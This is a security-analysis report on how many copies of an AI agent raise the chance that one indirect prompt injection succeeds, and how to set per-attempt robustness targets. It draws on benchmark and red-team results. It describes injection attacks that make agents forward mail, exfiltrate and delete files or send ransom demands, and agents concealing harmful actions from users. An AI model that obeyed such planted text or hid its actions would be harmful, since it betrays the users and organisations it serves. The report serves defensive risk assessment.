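# Robustness targets for many copies of an AI agent when one successful manipulation is enough

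## How an agent is manipulated and why the number of copies matters

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools such as email, a web browser or a command line. Companies use agents to sort correspondence, summarise documents and write software. A company that runs one agent can run a thousand copies with little extra effort. Every copy reads text from outsiders, some of whom are trying to take over the agent. Robustness is the agent's ability to keep to its owner's task when it reads such text. Developers do not promise perfect robustness, so an organisation needs a robustness target, which is the highest attack success rate it will accept for each copy. That target depends on how many chances attackers get, which increases with the number of copies.

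### Agents, instances and fleets

A chatbot answers a question in one pass, while an agent works in a loop. It gathers information, picks an action, carries it out through a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, often many times before it finishes. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, divide the loop into eight stages, though simple agents skip some of them. Text from strangers mostly enters at retrieval, when the agent looks something up, and at observation, when it reads what a tool has returned. That text can influence the agent's next action, which may be making a payment or deleting a file.

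An instance is one running copy of an agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) ties the term to one context window (the text available to a model at a given moment) and the user who started it, so an instance is roughly a chat session. A fleet is all the instances that one organisation runs.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, discusses whether a hypothetical agent that starts seventeen instances of itself for a single job is one agent or seventeen. The answer may depend on whether the copies share only the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), or also its system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever set it up), or even the whole conversation so far. A court may have to settle this, but the answer doesn't affect the security calculation, which counts how often an instance reads a hostile text. It does matter for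 security that two instances with the same weights and system prompt also share any weakness in them.

### Prompt injection

An attacker who is the agent's user can try to manipulate it by typing instructions meant to override the developer's, which is called direct prompt injection. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who never deals with the agent but controls something it will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared file. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), makes this distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and notes that the victim of an indirect attack is often the agent's own user. From here on, "prompt injection" means the indirect kind, in which an instruction hidden in content the agent reads is meant to make it act for the attacker.

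Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect attacks, in which the attacker plants text where a model will retrieve it. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated these attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and on code-completion tools. They listed what an attacker might achieve, including data theft, fraud and control that lasts from one session to the next. They also recognized that a single text could affect millions of users if many people's models retrieve it.

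Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a stranger's email all reach the model as a single stream of text. NIST compares this to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, but language models offer no such separation. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as explaining that inside the model there is no "data" and no "instruction", only a prediction of the next token, or fragment of text. The NCSC therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. In its own guidance, it calls language models "inherently confusable" and tells security teams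 to manage prompt injection as a residual risk because no product will remove it.

Better filters help only up to a point, partly because attacks are changing. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering (deceiving people to manipulate them) more than crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. A filter that looks for suspicious strings is less likely to catch a message that reads like ordinary office correspondence.

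Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released in September with the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, illustrates prompt injection with an email example. An attacker sends an email with hidden text that tells an agent to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user later asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the email and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had asked it to. The attacker does not need to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes with almost no extra effort and can compromise every agent that summarises it.

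An email that fools one of the agents reading the thousand inboxes may fool all of them, so the attacker has a single chance at a very large gain. Or each agent that opens the email might separately fall for it or not, which gives the attacker a thousand chances at a smaller gain. Real fleets fall somewhere in between. The arithmetic is easiest to learn when the chances are separate.

### Attempts and success rates

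An attempt is one hostile text read once by one instance. The single email in the mailbox example counts as a thousand attempts once all thousand agents have read it. A thousand different emails to one agent would also count as a thousand attempts. The developer Willison (2026) described a test of the second kind, in which people emailed one agent about 6,000 times trying to make it leak a secret, and nobody succeeded.

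The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and it means very little unless the attacker and setting are specified. The *Technical Blog* of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reports on tests of agent hijacking, CAISI's term for indirect prompt injection against agents. The strongest existing attack on one model succeeded 11% of the time, while a new attack that testers developed against the same model succeeded 81% of the time, with no change to the agent.

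The testers in that exercise were adaptive attackers, meaning that they revised their attacks after seeing how the target responded. A static test instead replays a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that only adaptive attackers with ample resources give a fair test of a defence, and they support this by breaking twelve published defences. Anthropic accepts the need for adaptive tests but cautions that real attackers usually cannot practise on the exact system they mean to attack, and that each further try raises their chance of being caught. Setting a target therefore also requires assessing separately how far a laboratory figure overstates or understates the danger to a given company.

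Developers also publish a scenario-level success rate, the share of test scenarios in which at least one of a fixed number of attempts succeeds. Because this rate already covers several attempts, it cannot be used as the single-attempt success rate in the calculation that follows.

### The chance of at least one success

Call the attack success rate p and the number of attempts N. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)^N. In every other case the attacker has succeeded at least once, so the chance of at least one success is

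1 − (1 − p)^N

Anthropic measured a 0.1% attack success rate for Fable 5.1 on one benchmark of known attacks. At that rate, ten attempts give the attacker about a 1% chance of at least one success, and a thousand give a 63% chance. While this chance is small, it stays close to the number of attempts times the success rate, so doubling the attempts nearly doubles it. As it grows, it rises more slowly, because many of the additional successes occur when the attacker has already succeeded.

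The same formula shows why a success rate that looks low can still be too high. In a post on the browser agent built on its earlier model Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk". An attacker reaches even odds of at least one success after 69 attempts at a 1% rate, and after 693 attempts at 0.1%.

The formula assumes that p is the same for every attempt and that attempts are independent, meaning the outcome of one attempt gives no information about the outcome of the next.

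Neither assumption holds exactly. CAISI's results don't fit a constant success rate. It took five malicious tasks on which attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average and tried each attack 25 times. A model's output varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once can work later, and the average rose to 80%. With a constant p of 57%, the formula would have given practically 100%. The most likely reason for the gap is that some attacks nearly always worked and others hardly ever did, so the average described neither group. An adaptive attacker also breaks the constant-rate assumption by raising p as the campaign goes on.

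The formula requires statistical independence, which is a stronger condition than causal independence. Chan and colleagues call instances causally independent unless they interact or affect a shared entity, such as the same bank account. This means that one instance's failure does not cause another's. Two such instances can still fall for the same email, because both run the same model. A fleet of identical copies therefore has less statistical independence than one might expect from its size.

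### A company with a thousand instances

The calculations from here on use a single invented company. It runs 1,000 instances of an agent, and each reads 50 documents from outside the company every day. That makes 50,000 documents a day, or 18.25 million a year. The example assumes that one document in 10,000 is hostile, which gives five attempts a day, or 1,825 a year. This report calls attempts in real use "hostile exposures" and counts them over the whole fleet and a stated period. The company's tolerated risk, the chance of a serious breach per year that it accepts for the whole fleet, is 1%.

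None of these figures is a measurement. The share of hostile documents is the least certain, because it will differ between an agent that reads invoices from known suppliers and one that browses the open web. A reader with better figures can use them without changing the method.

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1% and that every success counts as a serious breach. The formula then gives the fleet an 84% chance of at least one breach in the year, compared with a tolerated 1%. An average instance encounters fewer than two hostile documents a year, so its own yearly risk is about 0.18%, and an engineer who looked at one copy might reasonably call it safe. At five hostile exposures a day across the fleet, the chance of at least one breach passes 50% after about four and a half months, or after two weeks if the success rate is 1%.

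If the company grows to 10,000 instances and everything else stays the same, it will have 18,250 hostile exposures a year. At a success rate of 0.1%, it should expect about 18 successful attacks a year, up from about two. Whether a fleet ten times larger needs copies that are ten times harder to manipulate depends on how losses combine, whether copies fail together, and what one compromised copy can reach.

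A loss is a weakest-link loss if compromising any one instance is enough to cause all of it. For example, if every instance holds the same key to the customer database, the attacker needs to compromise only one of them, and each additional copy gives the attacker another chance. An additive loss grows in proportion to the number of compromised instances, as it would if each instance could expose only its own user's mailbox. A company ten times the size would then lose ten times as many mailboxes on average, but the same share of them.

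An attacker has fewer independent chances when copies tend to fail together. If all 10,000 instances would react to a given email in exactly the same way, sending it to all of them is no more likely to succeed than sending it to one, but a success would compromise every instance. There is reason to expect some shared failures, since CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes families of attacks that often worked across different tasks and even across models from different developers.

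The NCSC advises designers to assess what a compromised copy can reach by imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If an agent can only read public web pages and write a summary, the worst outcome is a misleading summary. In one task CAISI tested, the agent had access to email and a cloud drive, and the attacker's goal was to make it send five of the user's largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and email the user a ransom demand.

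## Set a tolerated risk and derive the target for each hostile message

Weakest-link losses require a much stricter robustness target than additive losses, even if the agents run the same model and face the same attackers. An organisation therefore has to know how its losses combine before it can set a target.

### How losses combine

Economists studied this question for public goods such as flood defences, which protect everyone, whether or not they helped to pay. People's contributions to such goods do not always add up, although the standard theory assumed that they did. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, wrote the extreme "weakest-link" case as X = min xᵢ, where a community's protection X equals the smallest contribution xᵢ from any member. A sea wall works like this if each farmer builds one stretch, because the flood comes in over the lowest stretch. In the opposite,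 "best-shot" case, only the largest contribution counts. Cornes (2007) treats both as the ends of a range and also studies milder "weaker-link" cases, in which a low contribution reduces protection disproportionately but does not determine it alone.

Varian applied these ideas to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. He found that systems become more reliable as more people take part if reliability depends on everyone's total effort, but less reliable if it depends on the weakest link, because each newcomer might be the one who finds effort hardest and so makes the least.

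This result does not carry over directly to a fleet, because copies of one agent are nearly identical, and Varian also found that adding more participants leaves weakest-link reliability unchanged if they are all identical. A larger fleet is easier to breach, even if no copy is worse than the others, because it gives attackers more attempts, each with its own chance of success.

Much of this literature is about free riding, or leaving the effort to others. A company avoids this problem if it configures all its agents centrally, but not if it lets each department set up its own. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) offers some reassurance. Its experiments strongly confirmed the prediction that people free ride least under the weakest-link rule, where anyone who makes too little effort also spoils the result for themselves.

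In the running example, the expected loss depends heavily on how losses combine. Suppose the worst outcome is the loss of all 1,000 users' mailboxes. At an attack success rate of 0.1%, the company should expect about 1.8 successful attacks a year. If each instance can open only its own user's mailbox, the company should expect to lose about two mailboxes a year. If any instance can open all of them, the company has an 84% chance of losing all 1,000 that year, which is an expected loss of about 840. The expected loss is about 460 times as high when access is shared, even though the agents are equally robust in both cases.

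### When one success is enough

Security specialists often assume the weakest-link case. Willison, for example, calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless", because attackers will look for the ones it misses and need to steal data only once.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) challenges the assumption that one weakness is enough to ruin a user, since most internet users appear to get through each year unharmed. It argues that this is because criminals who attack people in bulk have to make a profit on average, after paying for the attempts that fail. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, similarly argues that blocking every attack is a sensible aim in high-assurance settings but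 the wrong one for the financially motivated crime that ordinary users face.

These arguments concern people with separate accounts, so they apply best to fleets in which each instance has access only to its own small set of assets. They apply poorly to a company whose instances all hold the key to the customer database, because one successful attack could repay the cost of any number of failed ones. They also assume that attacks are costly, but mass emails are cheap, and a hijacked agent can itself search a mailbox for valuable material. Google reports that attackers have begun to automate their work with AI agents, which lowers their costs further. The economics that protected most internet users in 2011 will probably protect agents less well.

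A company can tell which kind of loss it faces by comparing what an attacker gains from a first success with what they gain from a second. The loss is additive if the second success yields about as much as the first, and weakest-link if the first already gives the attacker everything worth having. A company may well face both kinds, for instance if most of its agents can read one mailbox each and a few use an administrator's account. It should then set a separate target for each group, or divide access so that fewer losses are weakest-link.

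### Risk per organisation or risk per agent

As a fleet grows, an organisation can keep either the fleet's total yearly risk or the risk per agent constant. If it keeps the total constant, the attack success rate it can accept falls in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. If it keeps the risk per agent constant, the acceptable success rate stays the same and the total risk grows with the fleet.

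The case for a fixed risk per agent is that the benefits also grow with the number of agents. A haulage firm with ten times as many lorries expects more accidents, and nobody concludes that each driver must be ten times as careful. A fixed risk per organisation can also look arbitrary. If ten separate companies with 1,000 instances each tolerate a 1% yearly risk, the chance that at least one suffers a breach in a year is nearly 10%. If they merged, the merged company would have to bring that down to 1%, although the same agents would be doing the same work.

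The argument for a fixed risk per organisation is that some losses are all-or-nothing. A company that could not survive the theft of its customer database would be no more likely to survive it if it ran more agents. If the ten merged companies pooled their databases, one breach would also expose all ten sets of customers.

That last point matters even to someone who cares only about the risk per agent. Suppose that any instance can expose the whole customer database, and that the company and its database both grow tenfold. If the attack success rate stays the same and the chance of a breach is small, a breach becomes about ten times as likely and exposes ten times as much data. The expected loss grows about a hundredfold in total and tenfold per agent. To keep the expected loss per agent steady, the company has to cut the attack success rate to about a tenth, the same cut it would need to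 keep the organisation's risk of a breach fixed. For additive losses, a constant success rate already keeps the expected loss per agent steady, and the company needs a tighter target only if it wants to limit the total.

### How aviation set its target

Aviation has one of the best-known numerical safety targets: a failure that would destroy an aircraft should have a probability of about 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per flight hour. An appendix to *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft systems, explains where the number came from. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours. They attributed roughly 10% of these to the aircraft's own systems, so they set a combined limit for all systems of one in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Checking every hazard against a combined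 limit proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each.

A company can follow the same steps. It starts from a total risk it can accept, decides how much of that risk to allow for its agents, and divides that share by the number of opportunities for failure. The regulators' inputs were rough (10% was an estimate and 100 an assumption), but the method produced a number that engineers could design to.

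Aviation's target is a rate per hour, so it doesn't become stricter as airlines buy more aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness defends this unit by arguing that time of exposure to risk "relates best to our lives". A passenger wants the next hour in the air to be safe and has little reason to care how many other aircraft are flying. Losses in aviation are also mostly additive, because one crash doesn't bring down the rest of the fleet.

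Besides using a rate, the FAA describes an acceptable catastrophic failure as one that nobody expects to happen in the whole operating life of all aircraft of a given type. The two standards can give different results. If a type of aircraft flies 50 million hours in total, a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a 5% chance of ever occurring. At 500 million hours the chance is 39%, which makes it hard to say that nobody expects the failure.

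Two other FAA rules matter to anyone borrowing the number. With very narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, so a small calculated probability cannot excuse a design in which one broken part brings down the aircraft. The numbers also apply only to hazards that engineers can control statistically, and the FAA excludes sabotage from the external events that an assessment considers. That exclusion matters here because attackers, unlike gusts of wind, look for the weakest agent.

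### From tolerated risk to a target

For a weakest-link loss with a fixed risk for the whole organisation, the target comes from turning around the formula for at least one success. Call the tolerated risk ε. The company needs

1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ ε

where N is now the number of hostile exposures in the period that ε covers. Moving (1 − p)^N to one side, taking the Nth root and solving for p gives

p ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/N) ≈ ε/N

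The approximation on the right is good when ε is small. It differs from the exact answer by about half a percent at a tolerated risk of 1%, and by about 5% at a tolerated risk of 10%. It is always stricter than the exact answer, so a company that uses it will not end up with more risk than it meant to accept.

In the running example, ε is 1% a year and N is 1,825 hostile exposures a year. The target is therefore about 5.5 × 10⁻⁶, or one success in roughly 182,000 attempts. Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 0.1% for Fable 5.1 on a benchmark of known attacks. If that result carries over to this company's agents, their rate is about 180 times the target.

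With 10,000 instances, each reading hostile messages at the same rate as before, the target falls to 5.5 × 10⁻⁷, or one success in about 1.8 million attempts. If the company ran ten times as many instances but kept the old target, its yearly risk would rise from 1% to about 9.6%.

The choice of ε is a business decision. A yearly risk of 1% is nearly a 10% chance of a serious breach within ten years. A company that wants the 1% to cover stolen passwords and dishonest employees as well can allot only part of it to its agents, as the Concorde regulators did with aircraft systems. If it allots them a tenth, the target for 1,000 instances is also 5.5 × 10⁻⁷.

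The target is usually much looser when losses are additive. Suppose each instance can open only its own user's mailbox, and the company considers losing ten or more mailboxes in a year a serious breach. Under the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare independent events, a 1% chance of ten or more losses corresponds to an average of about 4.1 a year. Spread over 1,825 exposures, this allows an attack success rate of about 0.23%, some 400 times looser than the weakest-link target. If attacks succeed 0.1% of the time, the chance of ten or more losses in a year is only about 1 in 50,000. However, these figures rely heavily on the attempts being independent, because a single email that fools many instances could take ten mailboxes at once.

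### How common hostile text is

The example assumes that one document in 10,000 is hostile. Researchers have begun to measure the real share, mostly on the public web because it is easy to search. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) covers 1.2 billion pages from the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public web archive. The researchers searched for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, then sorted the matches and checked samples and doubtful cases by hand to remove tutorials and news articles about it. This left 9,676 pages on 285 sites, or about one page in 124,000.

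Most of this text would not cause a serious breach. Khodayari and colleagues used two more search tools to bring the total to 15,387 injections. More than half were meant to make AI systems produce junk or otherwise malfunction. Thousands of others were meant to stop AI systems from reusing a site's content or to expose automated visitors. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or an agent's standing instructions, and 157 contained destructive commands. These last two kinds appeared on about 150 pages in total, or roughly one in every eight million pages searched.

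In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) found a similar pattern in the technical information that web servers send with each page and browsers do not display. Among 217 million responses, 30 sites sent injection attempts, 22 of them as pranks. Google also found mostly crude attempts when it searched Common Crawl, but the number it classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If that pace continued, the number would triple in a year. A company whose exposures grew at the same rate would need to cut its target to a third, even if it added no agents.

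Other channels look worse or remain unmeasured. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious items among 98,380 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users add to an agent. That is about one in 630, although the rate at which agents load malicious skills may differ. For email, which matters most to the company in the example, there is evidence of attacks but no measured rate. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda analysed a real campaign whose messages targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant, but Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

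The web figures could be too low or too high. Searches for known phrases can miss attacks written like ordinary correspondence, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media. Agents also don't read pages at random, and an attacker can write directly to a particular company. But about 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a page that browsers do not display. If an agent's browsing tool discards those parts, the agent never reads the injection and no attempt takes place. Many of the remaining exposures would be near-copies of one another, since 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections.

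With so much uncertainty, a company should calculate its target for several possible shares of hostile messages. The table gives these targets for a tolerated risk of 1% a year.

| Share of documents that are hostile | Hostile exposures a year (1,000 instances) | Target (1,000 instances) | Target (10,000 instances) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 18,250 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,825 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
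| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 18 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

For 1,000 instances with an attack success rate of 0.1%, a breach within the year is practically certain if one document in 1,000 is hostile. If one in a million is hostile, the chance is 1.8%, not far above what the company tolerates. The web counts suggest that the bottom row may be realistic for now for agents that only browse ordinary public pages. They don't support using it for agents that read incoming email or install skills from strangers.

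Today's counts may also be low because attacks on agents have rarely been profitable. Varian models a contest in which the chance of a system failing depends on the difference between the defender's effort and the attacker's. If attacking costs more relative to its reward than defending does, the attacker gives up and the defender needs only enough effort to keep deterring attacks. If attacking costs less relative to its reward, the defender has to make the greatest effort possible, and the attacker keeps trying. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication as agents become more capable and so more valuable to take over. A hostile share measured before that growth would be a poor guide to the number of exposures after it.

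### Mistakes in setting the target

The formula divides the tolerated risk by the number of hostile exposures, but it is easy to divide by the number of agents by mistake. In the running example, this mistake gives 1% divided by 1,000, or 10⁻⁵, which is close to the correct target of 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ only because each agent happens to meet about two hostile documents a year. If one document in 1,000 were hostile, each agent would meet about 18, and a fleet that only just met the 10⁻⁵ target would have a yearly risk of nearly 17%. Dividing by all 18.25 million documents gives a target 10,000 times too strict.

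Leaving out the time period can do even more damage. Someone told to keep the risk "below 1%" might divide 1% by the five hostile exposures that arrive each day and set a target of 0.2% per exposure. That would allow a 1% risk each day, or a 97% chance of a breach within a year. The tolerated risk and the number of exposures must cover the same period, which should be given with both figures.

An average success rate is misleading when attackers can choose their targets. Suppose 990 of the company's instances have an attack success rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, while ten that run an older model have a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴. The average is 5.5 × 10⁻⁶, which meets the target. The yearly risk is 1% if hostile documents reach all the instances evenly, but 60% if attackers find the ten weak instances and send all 1,825 documents to them.

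Attackers also have reason to single out instances with the most valuable access. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks that take about the same effort however many people they reach from attacks that take effort for each victim. Attackers who use the second approach reach far fewer people, so they need to identify victims who are worth more than average. A company makes those victims easy to identify if its website names the people who approve payments. The agents that read those people's email may then receive far more than one hostile document in 10,000, and those documents may be more carefully written.

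Attackers can choose which instances to attack and which attack to use, and in CAISI's tests the choice of attack made a large difference to the success rate. For a weakest-link loss, the company should therefore require its least robust group of instances to meet the target against the best attack it can find.

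## Measure how often attacks succeed and how certain the figure is

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and published attack success rates from 0% to 85.7%, depending on the kind of work the agent was doing, the number of attempts the attacker had and the protections that were running. To find out whether its own agents meet a target of 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ per attempt, the company in the running example has to work out which published rate comes closest to describing them and how wrong that rate could be.

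### Rates per attempt and per scenario

The target applies to a single attempt, so the company needs a success rate per attempt. But many published figures are success rates per scenario, which cover however many attempts the testers allowed.

The formula for at least one success does not reliably convert a per-attempt success rate into a per-scenario rate, or the reverse. In a browser test from February, Anthropic's attacker had ten attempts at each of 389 scenarios. Against the older model Claude Sonnet 4.5, attacks succeeded in 20.5% of attempts and 54.2% of scenarios. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, about 90% of scenarios would have had at least one. Instead, some scenarios had several successes and nearly half had none. Dividing the scenario rate by ten would have given an estimate of 5.4% per attempt, about a quarter of the real figure.

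Testers also differ on what counts as an attempt. In that browser test, Anthropic counted only the injections that the model viewed, which fits the definition used here. If testers count every text they plant, including those the agent never opens, the rate is lower. The company would then have to multiply that rate by the number of hostile texts sent to its agents, rather than the smaller number they read.

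### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. Its predecessor, the 2025 Agent Red Teaming competition, also invited the public to attack agents, but included only those that work through text-based tools. The Arena added coding agents and agents that operate a graphical interface with a mouse and keyboard.

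The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). Success rates by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Each scenario combined an ordinary task, a harmful action and a place where an attacker could plausibly put text, such as a product review or a comment in a code file. Participants could see the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to make the agent take. They wrote a text, watched how the agent responded and, if they thought the attack had worked, submitted it for judging. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if a program found that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's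 final answer concealed this from the user.

The concealment requirement lowers the published rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the concealment requirement in about 53% of those, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5 met the requirement in 24% of the attempts where it took the harmful action, so it must have taken that action in about 2% of all attempts, four times its published rate. If an agent forwards a month of internal messages to a stranger, the company has suffered a breach even if the agent mentions it afterwards. A company worried about theft should therefore start from the higher figures.

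The choice of denominator matters just as much. Participants submitted only 67,634 of their attempts for judging, and 12.8% of those succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues divide by all attempts, which suits the calculation here because an agent read a hostile text in each one. But many of those texts were early drafts. When the researchers reran only attacks that had already worked on at least one model, the success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 0.5% to 2.5%.

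Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single hostile text, because real attackers rarely see the conversation or know which tools the agent has. They also asked developers to switch off any filters that normally protect the models. A company that keeps such filters on and reveals little about its agents should do better against the same participants, but it cannot tell from the Arena how much better.

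### Results for newer models

Gray Swan has since built a benchmark of 1,804 attacks from its public competitions, covering 37 scenarios. It chose attacks that worked on many models. Anthropic published these results in September 2026 for the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 or 15 attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
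| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among models from other developers, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. The comparison is not quite even because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their specific protections against prompt injection and, as Anthropic understands it, tested the others through their public services, which may include such protections.

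Successes cluster here too, though less than in the browser test. At 0.4% per attempt, the formula gives a 5.8% chance that at least one of 15 attempts against Opus 5 succeeds, compared with the published 4.8%.

Participants developed these fixed attacks against other models. Anthropic leaves the models that the competitions targeted out of the comparison, because attacks tend to work best on the model they were written for. This makes the comparison fairer, but an attacker who worked directly on Fable 5.1 could probably achieve a success rate above 0.1%.

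OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on the safety of two of its models, also covers prompt injection. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that Sol scored 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. Its failure rate against indirect injection was therefore 2.87%, nearly 300 times its rate against direct injection. Only the indirect score is relevant to agents that read strangers' documents. If 2.87% were the success rate per attempt in the running example, the company's chance of a breach would pass 50% after 24 hostile exposures, or about five days. However, OpenAI and Anthropic ran different tests, so these scores don't show that Sol is about 30 times easier to manipulate than Fable 5.1.

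### Settings, safeguards and substitute models

In Anthropic's February tests of Opus 4.6, the success rate of attacks depended heavily on the setting. The tests used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks with practice. When Opus 4.6 worked as a coding agent, Shade failed in every scenario, even with 200 attempts at each. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and Shade succeeded at least once in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards reduced these figures to 9.7% and 57.1%. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use, because the test scenarios were simple and the agent could always find the injected text.

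The most vulnerable type of interface varies between evaluations and isn't always the graphical one. In the Arena, attacks succeeded most often on agents using text-based tools (4.8%), followed by graphical interfaces (3.1%) and coding (2.5%). On the newer benchmark, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time through a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% through tools. An agent that reads email through a mail tool and an agent that opens the same mailbox on a screen therefore need separate tests, even if both run the same model.

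The model that answers a request may also differ from the one it was sent to. When Anthropic's filters for dangerous cybersecurity or biology content block a request to Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead. In Anthropic's September browser test without safeguards against prompt injection, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded (2.64%). Older models handled about 16% of the attempts but accounted for 21 of the 29 successes. Attacks therefore succeeded roughly 12% of the time against the older models and 0.9% against Fable 5.1 itself. The rate for the company deploying the agents would depend on how often its documents trigger the switch, which could be rare for invoices and common for security reports.

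Comparing figures from different months is also risky. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded in 0.29% of attempts against Opus 4.6 in February and 2.64% against Fable 5.1 in September. This ninefold difference can't be attributed to the models alone, because Anthropic had also replaced the 389 scenarios with 110 others and used attacks that testers had developed against another model, Claude Opus 4.7. Mistakes in the set-up can distort comparisons too. Anthropic reports that Gray Swan found one in earlier evaluations, where newer models had reasoned before acting in runs labelled "without thinking".

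The company should look for a test that matches its own deployment in all these respects, and it will probably have to run that test itself.

### Sampling error when some attacks succeed

The 0.1% for Fable 5.1 is based on only five successful attacks in Anthropic's 7,124 runs, or 0.07% before rounding. With so few successes, the true rate is uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval for a count of five rare, independent events runs from about 1.6 to 11.7, so the true rate on this benchmark could plausibly be between 0.02% and 0.16%. For the company's 1,825 hostile exposures a year, the chance of at least one breach would be 34% at the low end and 95% at the high end.

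The real uncertainty is larger, because the runs were not independent. Gray Swan had only 1,804 attacks, so each must have been used in about four runs on average. The same caution applies to the Arena. Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for agents using tools, which is narrow because there were so many attempts. But a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so a different group of a few hundred people could easily have produced a rate well outside that interval.

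### What zero successes can prove

In the September browser test, Anthropic attacked Fable 5.1 ten times in each of 110 scenarios with its strongest safeguards on, and no attack succeeded. The true success rate could still be above zero, because a test of this size will often miss a small weakness.

As before, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

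(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no successful attacks in n attempts would be less than 1 in 20. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

For the browser test, 3 divided by 1,100 is 0.27%, about 500 times the company's target. At that attack success rate, the company would have a 99% chance of a breach somewhere in its fleet within a year. A perfect score on this test doesn't rule out that rate.

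Even 0.27% is too optimistic, because the ten attempts within a scenario resemble one another. If Anthropic had happened to choose scenarios in which the agent is strong, extra attempts in the same scenarios would not have shown this. The cautious approach is to count each scenario once. Zero successes in 110 scenarios gives a bound of 2.7%, but on a different quantity, the share of scenarios in which an attacker with ten attempts would succeed.

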